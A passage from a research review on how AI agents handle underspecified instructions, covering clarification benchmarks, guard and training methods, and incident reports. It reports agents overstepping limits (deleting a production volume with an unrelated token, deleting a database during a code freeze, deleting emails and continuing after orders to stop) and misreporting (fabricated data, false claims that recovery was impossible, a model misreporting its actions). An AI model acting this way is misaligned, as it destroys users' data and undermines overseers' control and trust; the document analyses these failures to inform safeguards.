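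Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three research benchmarks and sorted the agents' responses into three groups. An agent could ask the user, state an assumption and proceed, or answer with no sign that it had noticed a gap. These are the shares when a question had lost every kind of information that it originally contained:

| Agent | Benchmark | Asks | States an assumption | Shows no awareness |
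|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| DR Tulu-8B | ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
| DR Tulu-8B | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Tongyi-DR | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
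| Tongyi-DR | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| Tongyi-DR | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

When only the limits on the topic were missing, no agent asked in more than 1.7% of runs on any benchmark.

In one example, the full question is about the benefits and risks of an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mainly about people who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across ResearchQA, the agents' scores fell by 60% to 65% when all the details were missing. The accuracy of their citations didn't change significantly, so a reader couldn't detect the drop by checking the sources.

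The score measures how well the answer serves the original question, which the agent never saw. But the question can still be complete without the missing detail, for example if it asks about using the drug for bleeding in general. Pu and colleagues tried to filter out such cases, while Wen and colleagues mainly checked that the right information was missing and the wording was natural. Some of the agents that "showed no awareness" may therefore have had nothing to notice. Still, the researchers' own searches suggest that people do leave out such details, and an agent that knows this could at least state which patients its answer is about.

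In three of the four conditions, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that didn't. A likely explanation, according to Wen and colleagues, is that agents state an assumption when the question is especially unclear, so those answers would have been worse anyway. The comparison therefore doesn't show that stating an assumption makes an answer worse.

### Recognising ambiguity without acting on it

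An agent may fail to ask for missing information because it doesn't notice the gap, or it may notice and answer anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to separate these two cases by giving ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. The models answered the questions in one condition and judged whether each was ambiguous in another.

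| Model | Calls ambiguous questions ambiguous | Calls clear questions ambiguous | Asks about ambiguous questions | Asks about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

All ten models asked about fewer than 5% of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie conclude that models know more about ambiguity than they show. The second column of figures weakens this conclusion, because a model that calls most questions ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous ones. Qwen2.5-14B hardly distinguished ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so moderately well, with a gap of about 24 points, so these two did recognize ambiguity that they rarely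 asked about. However, the task in the first condition was to answer the question directly, which may have discouraged the models from asking.

Background material made the models ask even fewer questions. When Su and Cardie added relevant Wikipedia passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of questions about ambiguous items fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. The passages helped the models find an answer but could not show which answer the user wanted. An agent given an inventory and a long access log might likewise become more likely to act, even if neither mentions the job that reads beta.

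*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working together on a task rarely asked about an ambiguous reference. They preferred to guess, and sometimes had to sort out the confusion later. Language models given the same conversations sometimes did ask. Asking few questions is therefore not a fault in itself, provided that a wrong guess is easy to correct.

### When the missing information arrives later

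When an assistant guesses wrong, the user can add the missing detail in the next message. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested whether models make good use of details added this way. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user mentions only in later messages that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

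Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction was split over several messages than when it was given complete. The models reached 95.1% of their normal performance when they received all the pieces in a single message, so the splitting itself accounted for little of the drop. Their best attempts were only 16% worse in conversation, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. In a further test, limited to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the problem appeared even when the information was spread over just two messages.

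Laban and Hayashi attribute much of the loss to models proposing complete solutions before they had the necessary facts. The models filled the gaps with assumptions, then kept relying on those solutions after the user had supplied the facts. Repeating the information at the end recovered only part of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% in conversation, 76.6% when the user repeated everything in a final message, and 90.9% when it received the same pieces in one message with no earlier conversation. Since the final message contained all the information, the earlier conversation must have caused most of the gap between the last two scores.

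*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of ability. Liu, Zhu and colleagues report that a method based on this idea greatly reduces the loss. Models do well when they get all the pieces in one message, which supports the view that they have the ability. But the models in the 2025 experiment, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now well behind the best available, so the 39% figure may not apply to current ones.

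### Why agents guess

Agents may guess because they have no easy way to ask. Codex-5.1-mini asked questions in 31.8% of its UnderSpecBench runs in the Codex harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after producing a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex has a built-in action for asking, but they did not test this explanation by adding one to OpenCode. The extra questions did not reduce harm. The model crossed a boundary in 32.6% of all runs in Codex and 32.2% in OpenCode, and its rate of safe successes was 10 percentage points lower in Codex. The questions seem to have replaced trial runs and correct actions rather than harmful actions.

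Giving an agent a tool for asking questions doesn't guarantee that it will use it. All the models in LHAW had the same tool, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 used it in 73% of its attempts on MCP-Atlas and 11% on SWE-Bench Pro. Gemini 3 Flash never used it on SWE-Bench Pro. In Laban and Hayashi's conversations, the user volunteered everything, so the models didn't need to ask, but they still did badly.

Training probably matters more. In the same OpenCode harness, Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek V4 in 1.7%. GPT-5.4 and DR Tulu also shared a harness and tools, but with the least complete questions GPT-5.4 asked in at least 12.6% of runs and DR Tulu in at most 1.0%. Differences this large must come mainly from the models. Su and Cardie point to training that rewards a finished answer over a question, as do Ji and colleagues. This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither group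 trained the same model under two different rewards.

The agents may also treat the request as complete and assume that any limit the user didn't mention doesn't exist. This would explain some of the over-broad actions in UnderSpecBench, but not how an agent chooses a branch when the user says "the old one". In that case, the agent fills the gap with whatever seems most likely, which is closer to a default rule. Wen and colleagues found signs that agents also do this when they search. As questions became less specific, fewer of the search terms came from the user's question, and more came from outside the question, the earlier searches and the documents the agent had found. Those terms apparently came from the agents' training.

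Unlike ClosureBench, none of these experiments changes the rule for missing information while keeping the instruction fixed. A tester could do this by adding one sentence to an UnderSpecBench prompt, saying either that the user has listed every limit or that other limits may apply. If an agent acted the same way in both cases, its behaviour would not depend on whether the list of limits was complete.

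## Failures in deployed assistants

In experiments, researchers know what information the agent is missing because they deleted it from the instruction. After a real accident, someone has to work this out from the user's account, some screenshots and often the agent's own explanation. That explanation is weak evidence because a language model writes it afterwards, in reply to an upset user, and it may only be a plausible story that fits the commands in the conversation.

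### A staging volume that held production data

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by its founder, Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's production database in April 2026. The agent, Cursor running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them, when it found a credential that didn't match.

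The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at the hosting company Railway. It needed an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Railway's system deleted the volume, which held production data, in nine seconds without requiring confirmation.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. If that is accurate, the agent had no record linking the volume to production and acted as if there were no link. An assistant that deletes beta because the log shows no reads makes the same mistake.

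Ji and colleagues blame the instruction for not enforcing what they take to be the user's intent, that the agent stay within staging. Crane's account does not fit this explanation well. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and its rules prohibited destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user explicitly requested them. (Git is a program for tracking versions of code.) The agent lacked a fact about the volume, and adding "stay within staging" would probably not have helped either, since an agent that believed the volume belonged to staging would have thought it was complying.

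The rule about git has a gap, because deleting a volume is not a git command. An agent that assumes anything its rules don't forbid is allowed could have deleted the volume without literally breaking them. There is no sign that this agent reasoned that way, and in its message to Crane it treated the rule as covering the deletion.

People at PocketOS had made a similar assumption about the token. They created it to add and remove web domains, and they didn't suspect that it could also delete volumes because Railway gave no warning. Railway's documentation did state that wiping a volume deletes its backups, which were stored on the volume itself.

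The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the records from payments, calendars and emails. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the data was eventually recovered and advises caution about details that come from the chatbot itself.

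### A folder that was never created

In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta was experimenting with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* describes him as a curious experimenter, not a developer. He asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the agent correctly said that it couldn't rename a folder while working inside it, and proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files.

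The command to create the folder failed, but the agent moved the files as if the folder existed. The moves overwrote all but one of the files, and attempts to undo the damage reportedly failed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*. This can happen because some move commands treat the destination folder's name as a new name for the file if the folder doesn't exist. Each file then replaces the one before it.

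The agent had a record of issuing the command but no confirmation that it had worked. It apparently applied a default rule that a command succeeds unless something prevents it. This is McCarthy's rule about boats and rivers, and an agent could hardly work without some version of it. But here the next step could destroy files, and listing the parent folder would have shown whether the new folder was there.

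Gupta wrote about the episode under the name anuraag2601, in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. In a message quoted by a reader, the agent suggests that the command "likely failed silently". If it did, the agent took the absence of an error message to mean that the command had succeeded, which is justified only for commands that report every failure. If the command did print an error, the agent overlooked it. The surviving files can't be used to tell which happened, because they would look the same in both cases.

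The agent also told Gupta that it had sent his files to "an unknown location" and that security restrictions prevented it from searching outside the project. If the moves had overwritten the files, a wider search would have found nothing. The agent presented one guess about what had happened as an established fact.

### Empty queries during a code freeze

In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit, a service that builds software from plain-language requests, deleted a live database during a code freeze. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was experimenting with the agent and had ordered the freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the agent later told Lemkin it had panicked in response to empty queries and had violated explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Lemkin had also told it to "always show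 all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025).

An empty result can mean that the data does not exist or that the query looked in the wrong place. An agent that assumed the first might conclude that the database was already empty and safe to reset. That would be a closed-world error, but the agent's explanation mentions only panic. Even that explanation is weak evidence. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, and a question phrased that way encourages a model to agree and apologise.

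The freeze applied even to an empty database, so the agent would have broken the instruction whatever it inferred about the database's contents. Telling the agent what the database contained might have removed a reason for deleting it, but the freeze was already a sufficient reason not to.

Lemkin also accused the agent of fabricating reports and user data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) likewise treats the fake data as a separate complaint from the deletion. The agent invented this material, which is a different failure from making a mistaken closed-world assumption.

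The agent's claim that nobody could recover the database is harder to classify. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation describes a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. The agent may have assumed that no recovery method existed because it had no information about one, or it may have made the claim up. Lemkin seems to have believed it. A false "no" is dangerous here because a user who accepts it may stop trying to recover the data.

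### How a summary loses a limit

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". In a post quoted by Willison (2026), she wrote that this had worked well on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction". The agent began deleting emails. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that it deleted more than 200 before it stopped, although the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* describes only an attempt to delete.

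*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) explains how widely used coding agents use compaction to cope with a model's limited input. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent's software resends the conversation each time, along with the results of earlier commands. When this material nears the length limit, the software replaces it with a shorter version, usually a summary written by the model. Later calls contain the summary and whatever has happened since. When the limit approaches again, the software summarises the old summary together with the newer material.

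A detail left out of the first summary therefore doesn't return by itself. The software often keeps the full history in storage, but the model no longer receives it. Rereading it for each new summary would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that if a session is 800,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, a fresh 100,000-token summary would cost $13 with Claude Fable 5 and take about 26 minutes to write.

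A summary of Yue's conversation might read "The user wants to clear old email from this inbox." The model would receive the same sentence whether she had never asked to approve deletions, had asked and changed her mind, or had asked and the summary had dropped it. An agent that assumes the summary includes all her prohibitions would conclude that she had set no such limit. Her authority over her own wishes could justify that assumption for a list she wrote herself, but software wrote this summary. The agent should treat her wishes about approval as unknown.

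When a summary omits an instruction, the effect depends on the agent's default about permission. An agent that needs explicit permission to delete email will stop and ask again if the summary omits that permission. But an agent that may delete email unless forbidden can delete the user's messages if the summary omits the prohibition.

Tirmazi and colleagues also tested Anthropic's compaction service on a list of 15,000 items, telling it that the result would be used only to answer whether a given item was on the list. Answers based on the compacted version were close to random guessing, and a control experiment showed that the errors came from information lost in compaction. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure designed for such questions, did substantially better at the same size. The test shows that an agent can't infer from an item's absence in a summary that the item was absent from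 the original. It doesn't measure how often summaries drop limits, since one short instruction is much easier to keep than 15,000 items.

The evidence that compaction caused Yue's loss is her own account. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* repeats it, and CoClaw, a site that covers OpenClaw, cautions that the software's documentation does not independently confirm it. The success with the small inbox fits her explanation, since a short conversation wouldn't need a summary, but the two inboxes may have differed in other ways.

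### Separating the causes

| Case | What the user wanted | Missing or unconfirmed | What seems to have filled the gap | What the gap does not explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A routine task in staging | Whether production used the volume | The deletion affects only staging | Deleting without a request |
| Gemini CLI | Files moved to a new folder | Whether the folder existed | The command worked | An error message, if there was one |
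| Replit | No changes during the freeze | Why the queries were empty | Not known | The broken freeze and the invented data |
| OpenClaw | Suggestions only | The need for approval | The user has set no such limit | Continuing after orders to stop |

Broad credentials and poor backups explain the damage from a mistake better than they explain why an agent made it. If the PocketOS token had worked only for web domains, Railway would have rejected the deletion, but the agent would still have attempted it on a guess. With a separate, recent backup, the company would have lost less from the same error. These are good reasons to add safeguards outside the model, but they don't count against the view that the agent wrongly treated an open question as settled.

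The agent's disobedience counts against the missing-fact explanation, because an agent that ignores instructions may go wrong even when no fact is missing. Yue in effect restored the missing limit when she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", and then "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept going, and she reportedly had to shut it down from the computer it was running on. A lost instruction may explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after she sent new ones.

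The model may not have seen her orders in time. In the common design that Tirmazi and colleagues describe, the software accepts the user's next message only after the model has finished requesting actions, and one message can set off dozens of rounds of actions. If OpenClaw worked this way, her orders would have waited in a queue while the deletions continued. This is conjecture, but it would make the later failure a fault in the software around the model rather than disobedience or a closed-world error.

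The Gemini CLI incident is the clearest candidate for an unsafe default, unless the agent simply overlooked an error message. The PocketOS incident is the next clearest, though the agent also took a destructive action nobody had requested. On the available evidence, the Replit deletion does not belong in this group.

Ji and colleagues call underspecified instructions one of the core causes of incidents like those at Replit, Gemini CLI and PocketOS. Their test, UnderSpecBench, shows that vague wording can lead agents to overstep, but vague wording is a poor explanation for these accidents, since Lemkin had ordered a freeze and Gupta's request was fairly clear. A principal can also supply the false premise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that had been told they had no internet access and mistook real organisations'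 systems for part of a test.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers have begun to treat failures to stay within scope as a reason not to release a model. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to handle complex tasks with less human help. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that the model had problems with "scope authorization". The model pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had or hadn't done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and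 authorisation".

OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task go beyond their intended scope. It reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. But according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the UK's AI Security Institute found in simulations that GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognised an action as out of scope and took it anyway, in some cases because nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

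When an agent has already recognised that an action is out of scope, "nobody forbade it" is an excuse, even though it sounds like the rule that treats a list of prohibitions as complete. The public reports on GPT-6.1 don't separate cases where the model misjudged its scope from cases where it knew the scope and exceeded it. The two faults probably need different remedies, since more information about what the user allows would help only with the first.

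OpenAI also has a reason not to make its models stop at every gap. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 had become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. An agent can't always tell an obstacle it may push through from a limit on its scope. At PocketOS, a mismatched credential was an obstacle to the task, and the agent pushed through it.

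OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the new model follows the user's directions more closely when it makes slides, documents and spreadsheets. That improvement would not necessarily stop a model from deleting a volume without asking.

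## Checking, asking or assuming

An assistant that notices a gap in its instructions or records can look for the missing information itself, as the Unix softbot did when it listed a directory. It can also ask the user, assume an answer and say so, or assume one silently. Microsoft's *Scope services when in doubt*, a guideline for designers of AI products, gives the example of an assistant that isn't sure whom to call. Asking "Do you mean Bill G. or Bill C.?" can be less trouble for the user than a call to the wrong person. The guideline advises designers to make the system estimate its uncertainty and do less when it is unsure. It gives no threshold for how unsure the system must be, but one can be calculated.

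### What a question has to achieve

Suppose that a correct action is worth G to the user, a wrong one costs L, and a question costs c. Let p be the chance that the assistant gets it right by guessing, and q the chance that it gets it right after an answer. Then

guessing is worth pG − (1 − p)L

asking is worth qG − (1 − q)L − c

Asking is therefore better when (q − p)(G + L) > c, that is, when the improvement in the odds, multiplied by what is at stake, outweighs the burden of asking.

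Whitten, Chen and Baddam (2026), in *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction*, use this reasoning to choose between guessing and asking in a game where an agent builds structures out of blocks. The instructions often omit a colour or a number. A correct build earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and each question deducts 5. If the chance of a correct build is p without asking and q after one question, the expected score is 20p − 10 for guessing and 20q − 15 for asking. Asking is therefore better only if it raises the chance of success by more than 25 percentage points.

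If the number of blocks is missing and the agent gets everything else right, its options compare as follows.

| Choice | Chance of success | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Always build three | 53% | 0.6 |
| Copy a neighbouring stack, or else build three | 65% | 3 |
| Ask "How many blocks should be in the stack?" | 77% | 0.4 |
| Ask a question that always gets the right answer | 100% | 5 |

Asking the vague question is less useful than making the better guess. The question leads to errors 23% of the time because the language model that answers it is given only the coordinates of the finished structure, not the instruction, so it can't identify which stack the agent means. Whitten and colleagues therefore have the agent name a colour in its question, which lets the other model find the stack by counting blocks of that colour.

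The agent built by Whitten and colleagues asks whenever a guess has less than a 75% chance of success. That threshold assumes that answers are almost always right. If they were right 90% of the time, the threshold would fall to 65%, and the agent might as well guess. Removing the questions lowered the share of correct builds from 94.6% to 76.7%. With the questions included, 54.8% of failures came from the model that answered them.

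### When a mistake cannot be undone

Every wrong build in the game loses 10 points, but the harm from a wrong deletion can far exceed the benefit of a right one. Suppose there is a 95% chance that nobody uses beta, and deleting an unused database is worth 10 points. Asking the engineer deducts 5 points, and because she doesn't know about the twice-yearly job, she will say nothing uses beta. Reading the schedule of automatic jobs deducts 1 point and misses one relevant job in 50.

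| Choice | If a wrong deletion costs 10 | If it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave beta alone | 0 | 0 |
| Delete beta without checking | 9.0 | −40.5 |
| Ask the engineer, then delete beta | 4.0 | −45.5 |
| Read the schedule, and delete beta if no job reads it | 8.5 | 7.5 |

If the company can easily restore beta, the assistant should delete it without checking, because the effort of checking slightly outweighs the benefit. If the loss is permanent, the assistant should delete beta without checking only if the chance that nobody uses it is above 99%. Asking the engineer makes things worse in both cases, because her answer contains no information about the job.

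The assistant can also keep a copy of beta, which reduces the loss from a wrong deletion rather than the uncertainty. If keeping the copy takes 1 point and reduces that loss from 1,000 points to 10, then deleting is worth 8 points even without checking the schedule. The copy also gives the engineer time to correct an assumption the assistant has stated.

These numbers are invented, and an assistant would rarely have good ones. When a wrong deletion loses 1,000 points, a 99% chance that nobody uses beta makes the deletion worth −0.1 points, while a 99.9% chance makes it worth 9. An assistant that can't tell these two probabilities apart can't use the formula to justify an irreversible act, so it needs to do a better check or make a copy first.

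### Looking before each change

*ACCORD*, the study that separated missing facts from overlooked ones, also proposes a remedy for both. Before the main agent changes anything, a second language model, called the grounding agent, rereads the history for relevant facts and can make read-only calls to find others. It then approves or rejects the change. After a rejection, the main agent receives the conflicting evidence and tries again.

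In one example, a user asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, but her shopping cart already contains three other items. The agent will buy those as well unless it checks the cart and removes them before placing the order.

The table gives the share of tasks completed with and without the method. The baseline is ReAct, a standard design in which an agent alternates between reasoning and acting.

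| Test and model | ReAct | ACCORD |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, harder tasks, GPT-5-mini | 42.0% | 62.6% |
| AppWorld, harder tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.4% | 84.2% |
| AppWorld, harder tasks, Qwen3.5-27B | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini | 70.6% | 78.0% |

Most of the 20.6-point gain in the first row came from two instructions added to the main agent's prompt, to explore its surroundings before acting and to inspect contents instead of guessing them. These raised GPT-5-mini's score to 60.4%, and the grounding agent, a second model, added the last 2.2 points. The grounding agent contributed more on the easier AppWorld tasks, where it added 6 of the 14.3 points gained.

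Exploring only at the start didn't help. On the easier tasks, adding only the instruction to explore lowered the score from 63.7% to 61.9%, perhaps because the useful facts were many steps back by the time the agent needed them. Self-criticism didn't help either. When GPT-5-mini reviewed its own proposed changes without gathering new evidence, it often rejected them because of wrong assumptions about the environment.

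The extra checks make each task more expensive. The procedure also limits the number of rejections, after which a change goes ahead even if the grounding agent objects. This keeps a shopping agent from looping endlessly, but an agent that deletes databases should stop when it reaches the limit. The method also depends on what the agent's tools can read. If none of them can open the job schedule, the grounding agent can't find the job that reads beta.

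### Tracing the details of an action

Another kind of check asks where the details of a proposed action came from. She and colleagues built ProvenanceGuard, which uses a language model to examine each action that would change something:

1. **Tool.** Does the chosen tool suit the task? An agent that has to request $30 from Daniel should not use a tool that sends him money.
2. **Details.** Does each value come from the request or from earlier results? A payment of $1,700 can follow from two months' rent at $850, but nothing in a request for $30 supports a payment of $300.
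3. **Interpretation.** Does the context leave only one reasonable action? If a user says to "handle" a payment request, the agent could pay it or decline it, so it should ask.

The guard exempts text that the agent is supposed to write, such as the body of an email. For the third check, the guard doesn't show the language model the proposed action, because the model might just find reasons to justify it.

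She and colleagues tested the guard on recorded runs, using 11 models to do the checking. They compared it with a single prompt for checking whether an action fits the request. The runs came from Agent-SafetyBench cases with missing information and from WorkBench, which supplies the correct actions for each task.

| | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 2.1% |
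| Bad runs missed, WorkBench | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Good runs interrupted, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs interrupted, WorkBench | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The guard did best on incomplete requests. The third row covers only 34 runs, too few to establish whether the guard interrupts good work more often. Checking a case cost about 1.1 cents, versus 0.3 cents for the single prompt. Because the runs were recordings, the experiment measures how well the guard detects errors, but not how the tasks would have turned out after an interruption.

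The guard might still let an agent delete beta, because the name "beta" comes from the inventory, so every detail of the command has a source, and the claim that nobody uses beta doesn't appear in the command. The guard also doesn't check whether the agent's plan is right, and She and colleagues acknowledge that an action can match a wrong plan. The third check would catch the problem only if the model detected that "nobody uses" could mean either "nobody has used for 90 days" or "nobody uses at all".

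### Deciding when to ask

An agent can have low confidence for different reasons, and only some of them clearly call for a question. A shopping agent should clearly ask if the user said "find me a shirt" and gave no size, but not necessarily if it is unsure because many shirts look alike. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore has the agent report its confidence in the next action separately from its uncertainty about the request. The uncertainty is 0 if the request is complete, 0.5 if the user probably has a preference that they didn't state, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent must ask if the uncertainty is 0.5 or above.

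Matsnev tested this on shopping and household tasks, half of which were missing some information. Reporting the two numbers separately instead of a single confidence score raised the F1 score by about 0.28, averaged over five models. F1 combines the share of questions that were needed with the share of incomplete tasks on which the agent asked.

The average F1 was 0.68 on the household tasks and 0.46 on the shopping tasks. Since half of the tasks were incomplete, an agent that asked every time would score about 0.67. The method therefore did about as well as constant asking on the household tasks and worse on the shopping tasks, although constant asking would annoy users more. The models also differed widely in how often they asked, with GLM-4.7 asking on 83% of the incomplete shopping tasks and GPT-5.1 on 11%.

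Reporting the extra number slightly lowered the average success rate across all the tests, to 27.0%, compared with 28.6% for the simplest method. Matsnev found that agents sometimes spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task. GPT-5.1's confidence was also higher than its success rate on every test. An agent that overestimates p in this way will ask too few questions.

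*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) had already offered a way to correct for unreliable confidence, using a statistical method called conformal prediction. A language model proposes several next steps for a robot, and a program adds "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and the program discards those below a threshold. If only one option remains and it is a proposed step, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks for help.

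The designer sets the threshold using past cases in which the right option is known. Suppose she has 99 such cases and wants the right option to meet the threshold in at least 90% of new ones. She looks up the probability the model gave the right option in each past case and uses the tenth lowest as the threshold. If new cases resemble the old ones, this works even when the model's probabilities are badly wrong.

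Say the threshold is 0.12, and the model gives these probabilities for the engineer's request:

| Option | Probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete alpha and beta | 0.50 | Yes |
| Delete alpha only | 0.35 | Yes |
| An option not listed here | 0.10 | No |
| Archive both | 0.05 | No |

Two options remain, so the assistant asks. The unlisted option lets it recognise that its list may be incomplete, which Kautz's plan recogniser could not do when it met the bank guard. But the program has discarded that option here, so if the engineer actually wanted to move the databases to another company, the question "Both, or just alpha?" would not cover it.

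The 90% is also an average over all cases, and the failures could include the most damaging ones. For deletions, the designer could require 99.9%, but she would then need at least 999 past cases, and the assistant would probably ask much more often.

### Training models to ask better questions

As the block game showed, a vague question can be worth less than a guess. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train a small model to ask questions on an agent's behalf. They reward each question by

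log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)

averaged over the words and word pieces in the goal. This measures how much the exchange raised the probability that the model assigns to the user's real goal. If the model doesn't ask, the reward is zero. During training, a simulated user reveals details only in reply to specific questions, because a more talkative one would let the model earn rewards with vague questions.

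One agent's average success on retail and airline tasks was 15.4% without the small model, 14.9% with the untrained version and 17.8% with the trained one. Training also made the small model step in less often, 1.3 times per task instead of 4.2. When Deng and colleagues instead rewarded questions that another language model judged to be good, the agent succeeded on 8.0% of the airline tasks, compared with 14.3% without the small model, so questions that seem good may not help the agent.

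These gains are small. With only 50 airline tasks, the trained small model's 3-point improvement over using no small model amounts to one or two tasks. The small model also doesn't decide whether to ask until the agent has used a tool and received the result. This works when a search fails, but it is too late if the tool has already deleted something.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, which uses separate rewards for when to ask and how to ask. In one example from its training data, a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" without giving a year, and the financial table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. When an untrained model asks "Could you provide more context?", the user repeats the request and the model gives a wrong total. The trained model asks which period the user means and answers correctly.

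The reward for how to ask compares the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. An unchanging copy of the model calculates this reward, so the model in training can't shift the standard. When the model in training did the scoring, it learned to ask for clarification on only 23% of ambiguous questions.

The reward for when to ask depends on whether the user's question was really ambiguous:

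| | Model asks | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

The model also earns a reward for a correct final answer. Li and colleagues removed parts of the training to see what each contributed. The last column shows the score, out of 1, for final answers when the model asked a question first.

| Training | Asks about ambiguous questions | Asks about clear questions | Score after asking |
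|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.768 |
| Only "how to ask" | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.733 |
| Only "when to ask" | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.700 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.657 |

The reward for timing made the model ask clarifying questions far more often, and the other reward made those questions more useful. Still, only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 100 questions, the fully trained model would ask for clarification on about 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones, so roughly 60% of its requests would be unnecessary.

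In both experiments, the simulated user also always had the right answer, unlike the engineer, who would confidently give a wrong answer about beta. A model trained this way may learn to ask the user for facts it should look up.

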